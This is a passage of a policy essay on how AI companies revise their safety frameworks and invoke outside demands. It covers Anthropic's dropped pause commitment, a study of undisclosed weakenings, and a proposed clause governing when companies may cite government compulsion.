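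### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it at length. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and said that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals. He had wanted to push companies to build safeguards, and to give regulators practices they could later require. He regretted that the original policy had given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment to pause.

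Karnofsky's most important argument was that a promise to pause can make a company's risk assessments less honest. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would trigger a pause of several years, the people who assess the model are under pressure to conclude that it has not. He also thought that ambitious but achievable goals would lead to more safety work, and that a company that paused alone would look alarmist and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit.

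Karnofsky described the rewrite mainly as a correction of design flaws and said that the lack of political will was not new. Anthropic's announcement emphasized the political climate more. The two accounts are compatible, because Karnofsky accepted that strong public support for slowing AI down might have changed his view. In both accounts, outside conditions mattered because of how Anthropic's leaders weighed the downsides.

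The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on. He cited an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, another critic, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic could never change them.

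Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it followed its procedure for doing so. It therefore didn't break its own rules, but it may still have misled people. When a company's staff present a policy as binding, the company gains trust from employees and supporters who might otherwise have objected to its work. It deserves less of that trust if it later relies on a right to amend the policy that its staff had played down.

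The critics agreed with Anthropic more than their tone suggests. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wanted the company held accountable. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more positively. They thought Anthropic would otherwise have had to fall behind or use its old exception, and that using the exception would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

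How much outside conditions excuse Anthropic depends partly on what it could have foreseen. Competition is a weak excuse for breaking its promise, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and its first policy contained an exception for an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. The political change was harder to predict, since governments were showing unusual interest in AI safety when Anthropic published the policy. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had misjudged what the environment would be like.

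Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Such a company would be relying on a competitor's written promises, which are weaker evidence of danger than a competitor's model without safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so its rewrite alone gives other companies no reason to remove theirs.

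### Did the Pentagon cause the rewrite?

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety framework on the day Defense Secretary Hegseth gave its chief executive an ultimatum over military use of Claude. Some readers suspected a connection, but CNN reported that it was "not clear" that the two were related.

Most of the evidence suggests that the ultimatum did not cause the rewrite. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to lift two bans in its usage policy. The promise Anthropic gave up was to pause the training of dangerous models, which the Pentagon had not asked about. Giving it up did nothing to meet Hegseth's demand, and two days later Anthropic refused that demand and kept both bans.

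The dates also suggest that the Pentagon's demands did not prompt the rewrite. Karnofsky said he first pressed for it in February 2025, months before the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and a year before the ultimatum. He has a stake in the matter, but his account fits the amount of work involved. Anthropic published its first Risk Report and Roadmap along with the new policy, and it could not have prepared all of this in a day.

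Months of tension with the administration may still have had a smaller influence, either by strengthening the case inside Anthropic for a more flexible policy or by affecting when it published the new version. Anthropic's reference to an anti-regulatory climate was broad enough to include that tension. Board minutes and dated drafts could show whether any passage changed after the talks with the Pentagon deteriorated, but Anthropic has not published them.

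Anthropic's announcement of the rewrite never mentioned the Pentagon, so even if the Pentagon did influence the rewrite, Anthropic did not use it as cover, which would mean exaggerating an outside influence rather than omitting it. Plenty of people would have believed Anthropic if it had blamed Hegseth's ultimatum.

### How much companies disclose when they revise

To judge whether a company's reasons explain its changes, readers need to know what it changed. Zhu measured how often companies tell them, comparing twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. The study contains 710 entries, most of which trace a commitment from one version to the next. The rest record new commitments.

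Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn that this specific commitment had changed, and in which direction. The strict standard counts a change as silent if the account omits it or mentions only the general type of commitment, while the lenient standard counts only complete omissions.

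| Finding | Changes counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing commitments that companies weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 230 of 306 | 75% |
| Silent changes, strict standard | 252 of 392 | 64% |
| Silent changes, lenient standard | 118 of 392 | 30% |
| Silent weakenings, strict standard | 130 of 187 | 70% |
| Silent strengthenings, strict standard | 28 of 54 | 52% |

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If we include them, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the share of weakenings falls from 75% to 70%.

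The gap between silent weakenings and silent strengthenings also depends on the standard. Under the lenient standard, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies therefore seem to omit both kinds of change about equally often, but to describe weakenings more vaguely when they do mention them. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. In one definition, it had replaced progress at about twice the rate of 2020–2024 with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is harder to test.

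When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety framework, it explained the main change, the end of the unilateral pause, at length but left readers uninformed about others. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which 58 were silent under the strict standard and 27 under the lenient one. Anthropic did not tell readers that it had moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document in a weaker form. A redline would at least have shown the deletion, but Anthropic published none for this version.

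The study has important weaknesses. Zhu wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round and carried out the checks, including on Anthropic's own policies. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on whether companies had announced a change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. But the overall rates changed by only a few percentage points. No similar figure exists for other industries, so we cannot say whether 64% is unusually high.

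Zhu did not code the reasons that companies gave, so the study measures whether they disclosed changes, not whether they used outside demands as cover. A company could list every change and still falsely blame a competitor, or hide a change without blaming anyone. Zhu also drew no conclusions about intent, since changelog writers may simply be more interested in what is new. Some entries do contain a reason, though. Microsoft wrote that, to align with regulation, it was adjusting how often it updates its framework, but it did not say that its reviews would become less frequent.

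Stelling and colleagues looked more closely at weakenings that companies had not clearly justified. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications, and it published no account of the change. Google DeepMind replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function" and began to treat low additional risk, compared with competitors' models, as a reason in favour of releasing a model. Stelling and colleagues contrasted these revisions with Anthropic's version 3.0, which was published during their study with extensive public reasoning.

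A company may simplify its public documents while improving its internal practice, but without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell this apart from a retreat. Because Anthropic gave reasons, its critics could compare each one with the text and argue about whether competition justified the end of the pause, while xAI gave its critics no reasons to examine. A rule that punished only false excuses would therefore give companies a motive to say nothing, unless it also required them to explain their changes.

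## Legal minimums and government clearance as reasons to do less

Governments also ask AI companies for more safety, and a company can use those requests as a reason to do less. It can weaken a strict promise to match what a new law requires and describe the change as compliance. It can also rely on an official's permission to release a model instead of judging for itself whether the model is safe.

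### How a minimum becomes an excuse

Suppose a company has promised safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and a new law then requires at least 5. The company lowers its promise to 5 and announces that it has aligned its policy with the law. The announcement is accurate, but the law didn't require any of the drop, because the company already complied at 8. Unlike the Pentagon's demand, which could explain some loosening, a legal minimum can't explain why a company that exceeded it moved down towards it. Microsoft came close to this kind of excuse when it cited regulation in making its framework reviews less frequent.

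A law can still lead an honest company to promise less without requiring it to. If a regulator can punish a company for breaking its published framework, every ambitious commitment in it becomes a legal risk, and a careful lawyer will advise publishing only what the law requires.

A company can avoid this problem by keeping one document for regulators and another for its voluntary promises, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do. This lets them keep promising more than the law requires, but the extra promises are in the document that is easier to change.

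METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, marks which passages come from the EU's code of practice for AI models, which from California's Senate Bill 53, and which from neither. A company that did the same could keep all its commitments in one document and still show readers which ones it had chosen to make. METR wrote the template with both sets of rules in mind, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

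### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, states that it is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
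|---|---|---|
| Size of harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation | OpenAI has handled persuasion outside this framework since 2025 | Covered, but without risk tiers so far |
| Stopping development | OpenAI must halt at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may not deploy a model while the risk is unacceptable; no explicit duty to halt development |
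| Less careful rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on four conditions | No such clause |
| Changes to the text | The chief executive or a designee decides, and the board may reverse the decision | The legal department oversees changes, two boards review important ones, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days |

The legal document is stricter in several places. It covers much smaller disasters, and it again includes manipulation as a risk. That addition is modest, because OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will do more good than testing beforehand. Still, because of the law, OpenAI now covers a risk that its voluntary framework had dropped.

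The voluntary framework is much stronger than the legal document on stopping development. OpenAI applies the legal document to models it has released, and to internal ones only in some cases. The document describes a top tier for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, but it sets no particular safeguards for that tier. OpenAI was applying the voluntary framework's Critical rule when it held back its largest training run in August 2026. It could delete that rule without breaking any commitment in the legal document.

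That possibility matters because OpenAI is now revising the Preparedness Framework. If the new version lacks the duty to halt, OpenAI could not blame California or EU law, since a legal minimum doesn't stop a company from promising more. The role of outside experts is also worth watching, because OpenAI wrote in the legal document only that it "may" seek their input.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

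Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before Senate Bill 53 took effect. Anthropic said then that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy, including where that policy goes beyond the law "or otherwise differs" from it, and rewrote the policy two months later.

The two documents now cover different risks, according to the account of its commitments that Anthropic updated in July 2026:

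- In both: chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that sabotage their developers' work or escape control, though Anthropic defines this risk differently in each.
- Only in the compliance framework: cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation.
- Only in the voluntary policy: the automation of research, including AI research.

Anthropic may therefore have removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy because the compliance framework already covered them. This is a simpler explanation than the change of view that Williams and Freund suggested. The old policy had never treated cyberattacks as a full category, only as a capability under "active assessment". Even so, the voluntary policy has no threshold for hacking, the danger that led Anthropic to restrict access to its Mythos model in April 2026.

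Some commitments got weaker when they moved into the compliance framework, as Zhu found for security audits. The framework does not seem to include the promise to pause, since Anthropic's published summaries of it mention nothing similar.

When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it argued that the law would ensure that companies' safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly later", once models became more capable or competition grew. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic openly gave up the pause, partly because of competition, and the law it had praised did not prevent this. Anthropic's argument was about transparency practices such as publishing a framework and test results, which it has kept. A reader in December could easily have concluded that the law would preserve every promise, though Anthropic never argued this.

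Williams and Freund pointed out that the contents of Anthropic's new Risk Reports broadly match what California and the EU already expect companies to report. Part of what Anthropic offered when it dropped its pause commitment was therefore something it had to prepare anyway, although no other leading developer publishes its reasons for going ahead in such a structured way.

Neither company used the law as cover in these documents. Both described their voluntary frameworks as going further than the law, and Anthropic did not cite the law as a reason for dropping the pause.

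### The case for a shared minimum

Anthropic (2025) endorsed Senate Bill 53 before it became law, and had good reason to. Safeguards take money and time, so a company that skips them can charge less or release sooner than a careful competitor. A law that binds both companies reduces that advantage and gives the careful one less reason to drop its safeguards.

Suppose five companies have safeguards that score 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, an average of 5. A law then sets a minimum of 5, and the two weakest companies rise to meet it. If the two strongest companies change nothing, the average rises to 6.2. If they both drop to the minimum, the average returns to 5, although the weakest company has still improved from 1 to 5.

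Whether that second outcome is an improvement depends on the danger. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon will look for the least protected model, so strengthening the weakest company's protections helps even if the others do less. With loss of control, the most capable models pose the greatest danger. If the careful companies also build those models, their drop from 9 and 7 could outweigh the law's gains elsewhere.

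Recent laws have probably not set a very high minimum. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Such laws require little new from careful companies, so they give those companies little honest reason to do less. But if legislators copy what companies already do, a company that weakens its voluntary framework now may also lower future legal minimums.

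Developers also have some influence over that minimum through the rules they propose. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write recent and pending state laws, including California's, into federal law. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers answer to a government agency with the authority to act on their test results. A company that asked for a rule has little basis for complaining later that the rule forced it to act as it did.

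Legislators can also guard against a weaker standard replacing a stronger one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that California may let companies comply with a federal law or guidance document instead, only if it is "substantially similar to, or more rigorous than" the state's own standards. European officials chose a standard that can rise as research advances. Companies that sign the EU's code promise a state-of-the-art framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice.

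### What official clearance can and cannot show

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main body for testing AI. Anthropic lists it among its outside testers, along with Britain's AI Security Institute and METR. Outside tests help a company judge its model, but the company still decides what to do with it.

President Trump expanded the government's role on 2 June 2026 with an executive order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the order called on companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. After lobbying, the administration reportedly cut this period from 90 days. If so, a company that called the review short and superficial might be objecting to something its own industry had asked for.

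Officials kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump on September 9 to publish it. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell which dangers the reviewers look for or what result would make them object. The public therefore learns very little from a company's statement that the government has reviewed its model, even if the statement is true.

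Government clearance can make people less safe if a company relies on it too much. Suppose a company's tests catch 80% of dangerous models, so 20% get through. If officials add tests that catch half of what the company misses, only 10% get through. But if the company cuts back because officials are also testing, and its tests catch only 40%, then 30% get through, more than before the government became involved. With these invented figures, the company's tests must catch at least 60% for the public to be no worse off.

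A company that cites clearance should have told officials what it knew. As in the Boyle case on military equipment, approval means little if the supplier didn't disclose a danger it knew about. This matters especially in a 30-day review, because the developer will have spent far longer with the model than the reviewers.

Officials can also ask a company to hold a model back. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at first, reportedly at the government's request. Such a request makes the release more cautious, but when officials drop their objection, the company can release the model widely and let people assume that the government found it safe. Officials may have dropped the objection for other reasons, such as pressure from customers or allies.

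### The Mythos directive and its reversal

A change in official permission can reveal little about a model's safety, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos models. In April, Anthropic chose to limit the first version to selected organisations, which would use its hacking ability to find and fix flaws in their software. On June 12, the administration issued an export-control directive that banned anyone who was not a US national, including foreign employees of American companies, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A day later, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

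| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The government bans foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| June 13 | Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| June 26 | Anthropic announces that the government has allowed Mythos 5 for selected American companies and agencies |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 is available to the public worldwide |

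The directive was binding, so Anthropic had to shut out foreign users. It went beyond the ban by shutting out Americans too, but it probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Doing so lost the company business and weakened no safeguard, so it looks like over-compliance from caution rather than an excuse to do less.

The ban did have one effect that could have reduced safety. Chatham House noted that such limits on foreign access restrict safety institutes outside the United States, which weakens the evidence about what a model can do. Britain's institute is one of Anthropic's regular testers. If Anthropic had stopped sharing these two models with the institute between June 12 and June 30, it could have truthfully blamed the directive, but from July onwards that explanation would have been cover.

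Within 18 days, the government went from a ban to allowing a full release. Its directive had restricted who could use the models, so lifting it was not a finding that their safeguards were adequate. Anthropic needed permission to release Mythos 5 and accurately said the government had given it, but permission explains only why the release was lawful. For Fable 5, Anthropic also gave a safety reason, that the model had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Outsiders can test that kind of claim, but they learn little about a model's safety from an official's change of mind.

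### The White House joint commitment

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a set of safety promises at the White House on September 29, 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

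The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems, to accept independent assessment, and to have an independent board committee review progress. The government announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters it was "a start".

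People disagreed about what the agreement might lead to. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path to a standard for self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race would reduce the risks. Duball described the agreement as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

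Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on deadlines with a government task force in early December. By December 31, each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have the board committee meet. The task force's vice chairs include Emil Michael, the official who had pressed Anthropic to drop its military restrictions.

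Much of this repeats what Anthropic had already promised, though companies that started with less have more to add. Anthropic already has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a public roadmap of safety goals, and a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee on safety, but the external auditor is a real addition to a legal document that said only that OpenAI "may" consult outsiders.

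None of the dated commitments requires a company to hold back a dangerous model, so they cannot replace OpenAI's duty to halt or the pause that Anthropic gave up. They also don't cancel any earlier promise. A company that dropped a stricter rule and cited the White House agreement would be using the agreement as cover, because the company could have kept both.

The auditors are the most valuable part of the agreement and the easiest to misuse. Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor in December, release a new model in January and truthfully tell the public that it has an independent auditor, months before that auditor reports anything.

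## Rules for when a company may invoke an outside demand

A company could decide in advance when it may blame an outsider for an unpopular change. It could add a compulsion clause to a commitment, specifying when and how the company may depart from that commitment because of an outside demand. Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company will respond to careful competitors but includes no procedure for a government order to drop a safeguard. Commercial contracts and data protection rules do include such procedures, and technology companies have made similar promises about government requests for customer data.

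### What ordinary contracts require

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) publishes a model force majeure clause that businesses can copy into their contracts. Under ICC (2020), a party is excused from its obligations only "if and to the extent" that it proves that the obstacle was beyond its reasonable control, that it could not reasonably have foreseen the obstacle when it signed, and that it could not reasonably have avoided the effects. For example, a supplier whose export licence covers half an order must still deliver that half.

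The party must also give notice without delay. If the notice is late, the party is excused only from the time it arrives, so it can't wait for the other side to complain and then excuse its earlier failures. It must take reasonable steps to limit the damage and resume performance once the obstacle is gone. If the obstacle lasts more than 120 days, either side may end the contract.

The ICC clause presumes that a government order, or "act of authority whether lawful or unlawful", was unforeseeable and beyond the party's control, so the party has to prove only that it could not have avoided the effects. That presumption would be too favorable to an AI company, which may have lobbied for the order and can often fight an unlawful one in court. The ICC lets parties delete government acts from its list of presumed events, and an AI company's clause should omit them.

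Under the ICC's separate hardship clause, a party must still perform its duties when they become more expensive than it expected. The two sides must negotiate new terms if the duties become excessively expensive because of an event the party could not have been expected to allow for. An AI company that would lose a customer or its technical lead by keeping a promise faces hardship at most.

The European Union's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad set out what a company must do when a government demands the data. Suppose a German hospital stores patient records with an American company, and an American agency orders the company to hand them over. The company must tell the hospital what the agency asked for and on what legal basis. If the law forbids telling the hospital, the company must try to have the ban lifted and keep proof that it tried. If it has reasonable grounds to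 think the order is unlawful, it must challenge the order and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. It must also keep any disclosure to the minimum. If the company can no longer keep its promises under the clauses, the hospital must stop sending data.

### A model clause

An AI company could adapt these rules to its safety commitments in seven terms. Each one blocks a different form of cover.

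1. The company may cite a demand as compulsion only if the demand is written and legally binding. This rules out blaming a phone call, a competitor or the political climate. A contract that the company chose to sign does not count, so it cannot create its own excuse.
2. The company publishes the demand before acting on it. If the law keeps the text secret, the company publishes the fact that the demand exists and names the law. The excuse starts on publication, so the company cannot exaggerate what officials wanted, or produce an old letter once critics appear.
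3. The company first brings any legal challenge for which it has reasonable grounds. This makes it harder to welcome a legally weak order in private and blame it in public.
4. The company departs no further than the demand requires. It cannot remove a safeguard worldwide because one country has banned it.
5. The company restores the commitment when the demand ends or a court strikes it down. It cannot turn a temporary order into a permanent retreat.
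6. The company publishes a redline of every change it makes at the same time. It cannot hide unrelated cuts among the required ones.
7. The company states that anything beyond the requirement is its own decision, and a named executive signs the statement. It cannot say "we had to" about a change that was only partly forced.

The clause bars a company from claiming it was forced to act when it chose to be cautious or even to drop a safeguard for money, though it does not prohibit either choice. A company can still follow the widest reading of an unclear order, as long as it says it is doing so out of caution.

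Excluding contracts would change current practice. Anthropic may redact parts of its public Risk Reports for "legal compliance", which it defines to include contractual obligations to third parties as well as export controls. Under that definition, a company can sign a confidentiality agreement and then cite it as a legal obligation to justify a redaction. Under the model clause, the company would have to describe that redaction as its own choice.

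The duty to challenge is the easiest term to evade, because a company that likes an order can find a lawyer who thinks a challenge would fail. The EU clauses reduce this problem by requiring the company to write down its legal assessment and show it to the data protection authority on request. An AI company could show its assessment to outside reviewers, who would at least notice if it was cursory.

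### How companies have kept similar promises

In *New steps to defend your data* (2020), Microsoft promised to challenge every government request for the data of business or public-sector customers where it had a lawful basis to do so. It also promised to compensate those customers' users if it disclosed their data in breach of EU privacy law.

Microsoft reports that between July and December 2025, law enforcement agencies around the world made 190 requests concerning its enterprise customers. In 96 cases, Microsoft rejected the request, the agency withdrew it or went to the customer instead, or there was no data. In the other 94, Microsoft had to hand over information, including customer content in 45. Three of the customers whose content went to American agencies were foreign and stored their data outside the United States.

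The agencies succeeded about half the time, which is consistent with a promise to fight only where the law allows it. The figures combine Microsoft's refusals with cases where it had nothing to give, so they do not show how hard it fought. They also leave out national security orders, which Microsoft reports separately. An AI company that adopted the model clause should separately count the demands it challenged and the challenges it won.

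In April 2025 Microsoft made a second promise, to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could keep services running if it lost in court. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) reported in *One year on* that the promise to contest such orders had become legally binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

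Within weeks, a case came up that the promise did not clearly cover. The United States had imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked his email account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Both statements could be true, since a company can block one person's account without cutting off the whole court. Lawfare called the episode an ambiguous precedent. An AI company that promises to contest any order to remove a safeguard should therefore say whether the promise covers an order to remove it for a single customer.

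The closest precedent from an AI company concerns privacy. OpenAI erases chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons. In 2025 The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI over copyright, persuaded a court to make it keep deleted chats indefinitely. OpenAI told users in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) which products the order covered. It asked the judge to reconsider, appealed, stored the data separately and promised to return to its normal practice if it won. In October it announced that the duty had ended on September 26.

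OpenAI would have met most of the model clause, with two lapses. It blamed the newspaper throughout, although a judge had issued the order. Its October update also told users that it no longer had to keep new data indefinitely, but left out an exception. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep saving new output from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites. The exception affected few users, but only readers of the court document would have known about it. For this reason, the clause requires the company to publish the demand itself as well as a summary.

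### What a missing canary reveals

Some demands come with a gag order that forbids the recipient to mention them. Companies have tried to work around this with warrant canaries, which are regular statements that they have not received a certain kind of secret demand. If a company receives such a demand, it stops making the statement, and readers can infer why.

In January 2015 the discussion site Reddit said it had "never received a National Security Letter", a type of secret FBI demand, or any other classified request for user information, according to Just Security. The statement was missing from its next yearly report. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users he had been "advised not to say anything one way or the other", Fortune (2016) reported. Apple had dropped a similar statement about Patriot Act orders two years earlier, according to Quartz's *Reddit's big hint that the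 government is watching you*.

The digital rights group EFF helped run a project that tracked warrant canaries, and its list grew from eleven to almost seventy in a year. Many companies updated their canaries late or never. Some canaries vanished and came back unchanged, and others disappeared along with the whole website. These lapses caused many false alarms, and EFF concluded that readers could only speculate about what a missing canary meant. The project then stopped monitoring them.

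A missing canary is weaker evidence of a secret order when companies are careless about publishing theirs. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of companies receive a secret order in a given year, and 90% of those remove their canary. If 10% of the other companies let theirs lapse through neglect, a missing canary indicates a real order only 32% of the time. If neglect falls to 1%, the figure rises to 83%. A canary is therefore useful only if the company publishes it on fixed dates in fixed words.

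An AI company could publish a warrant canary, in this case a quarterly statement that no government has secretly ordered it to weaken a safeguard. If the statement disappeared, readers would still not know which safeguard had changed or by how much. A dishonest company could also drop the statement to suggest a secret order that did not exist. A lapsed canary should therefore be treated only as a reason to ask questions, never as proof of compulsion under the clause.

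### Three invented demands

Suppose an AI company has adopted the clause along with three commitments: to close the account of any user it catches planning an attack on power or water systems, to let outside reviewers test every new model, and to publish a summary of what the reviewers find. It then receives three demands.

| Demand | Written and binding? | What the clause excuses | What the company must say |
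|---|---|---|---|
| A sealed court order to leave one suspect's account open for 60 days | Yes | Leaving that account open for 60 days | That a secret order exists, if the court allows it, and the full details once the seal lifts |
| A $200 million contract on condition that outsiders do not test the models supplied | Not before the company signs | Nothing | That it chose the contract over outside testing for those models |
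| An official's warning by phone to stop publishing test results | No | Nothing | If it gives way, that it decided to do so under pressure |

The police want the court order so that they can identify the suspect's accomplices. The company should ask the judge whether 30 days would be enough and whether it may disclose that it has received an order. The order concerns only the account, so the company's model should still refuse to help with an attack. On day 61 the company closes the account, unless the court has extended the order. The court compelled the company to delay the closure, and the company kept the rest of its commitment. If it instead stopped closing dangerous accounts altogether and blamed a secret order, it would break the clause, although outsiders might not find out until the order was unsealed.

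The result would be the same if the contract were worth $2 billion. The company can lawfully decline it, as Anthropic declined the Pentagon's terms. If it accepts, it must take responsibility for the choice and keep letting reviewers test the models it sells to everyone else. The clause also bars the company from signing quietly and announcing a year later that the contract prevents outside testing.

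In the phone call, the official says that publishing more bad results "would be remembered" when the company next applies for an export licence. The company should send the official its record of the call and ask for a formal order that states its legal basis. If the official issues one, the company should treat it like the court's order. If the official instead denies having made a threat, the company can keep publishing, with a letter on file that will be useful if the licence is refused. This demand is the weakest of the three in law, but refusing it may cost an exporter more than the $200 million contract.

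### Gag orders, threats and classified contracts

The clause works worst when the law forbids a company to admit that a demand exists. In January 2025 the British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order to keep the ability to read data in customers' iCloud accounts. Recipients may not disclose such notices, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, and the public learned of this one from a leak to the Washington Post. That February Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection, a feature that encrypted data so that even Apple could not read it, from British users.

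The notice was binding, and Apple challenged it. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* said Apple had "effectively complied" by withdrawing the feature. But Apple withdrew it only in Britain, and the government had sought access to the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple therefore seems to have conceded less than the government wanted.

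Apple's customers could not check any of this at the time. The government wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's lawsuit secret, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, refused. Figueiredo (2026), in *Apple revives UK encryption fight with second legal challenge*, reported that Apple's first challenge ended without a ruling on whether the notice was lawful. Apple filed another in 2026. On November 19, 2026, the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), gave a public judgment on the secrecy and put further details in two confidential judgments. They confirmed that Apple had received a notice, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. Officials had refused to admit this for almost two years.

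A company can fight the secrecy of a demand separately from the demand itself, and may win, but too late for customers who had to decide whether to stay. Secret demands are common. Microsoft told Congress that it receives thousands of them a year from the US government for data, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says it receives thousands of secret data requests each year*. The company's witness argued that investigators who want to search a physical office can keep the search secret for only 30 days. A similar limit on orders to AI companies would make the publication term far more useful, but only legislators or judges can impose one.

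If a company must describe every concession to a vague threat as its own decision, its account may omit the official who made the threat. A company that fears the official will be glad to leave him out. The clause should therefore let the company name the threat as a cause, and preferably require it to. "We stopped publishing because an official threatened our export licence, and we decided not to risk it" accurately describes what both the official and the company did. Such a statement may also provoke the official, so some companies will give way and say nothing.

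Under the clause, a company cannot use a classified contract as an excuse, because no contract counts as compulsion. Secrecy can still hide how much the company conceded, as with the unpublished parts of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. A company could refuse to sign unless the terms about safeguards are unclassified. If the customer will not agree, the company could have a director or trustee with security clearance read the whole contract and report publicly whether the published extracts represent it fairly. This is much weaker than publishing the terms, since the public has to trust that person.

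### Telling officials which demand will work

By publishing the clause, a company also tells officials what they must do before it will comply, so they know that an informal request, such as a phone call, won't be enough. Microsoft, for example, tells governments that they need a warrant or court order for the content of customers' files and a subpoena for other information, and that a request must name specific accounts.

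That is mostly an advantage. To issue a binding order, an official usually needs legal authority and has to leave a record that a court can review. Many informal requests would not meet those requirements. Suppose officials make ten informal requests a year, and a company without the clause grants four. With the clause, it refuses all ten, and officials turn some of them into orders. If they issue fewer than four orders, the company retreats less often than it would without the clause.

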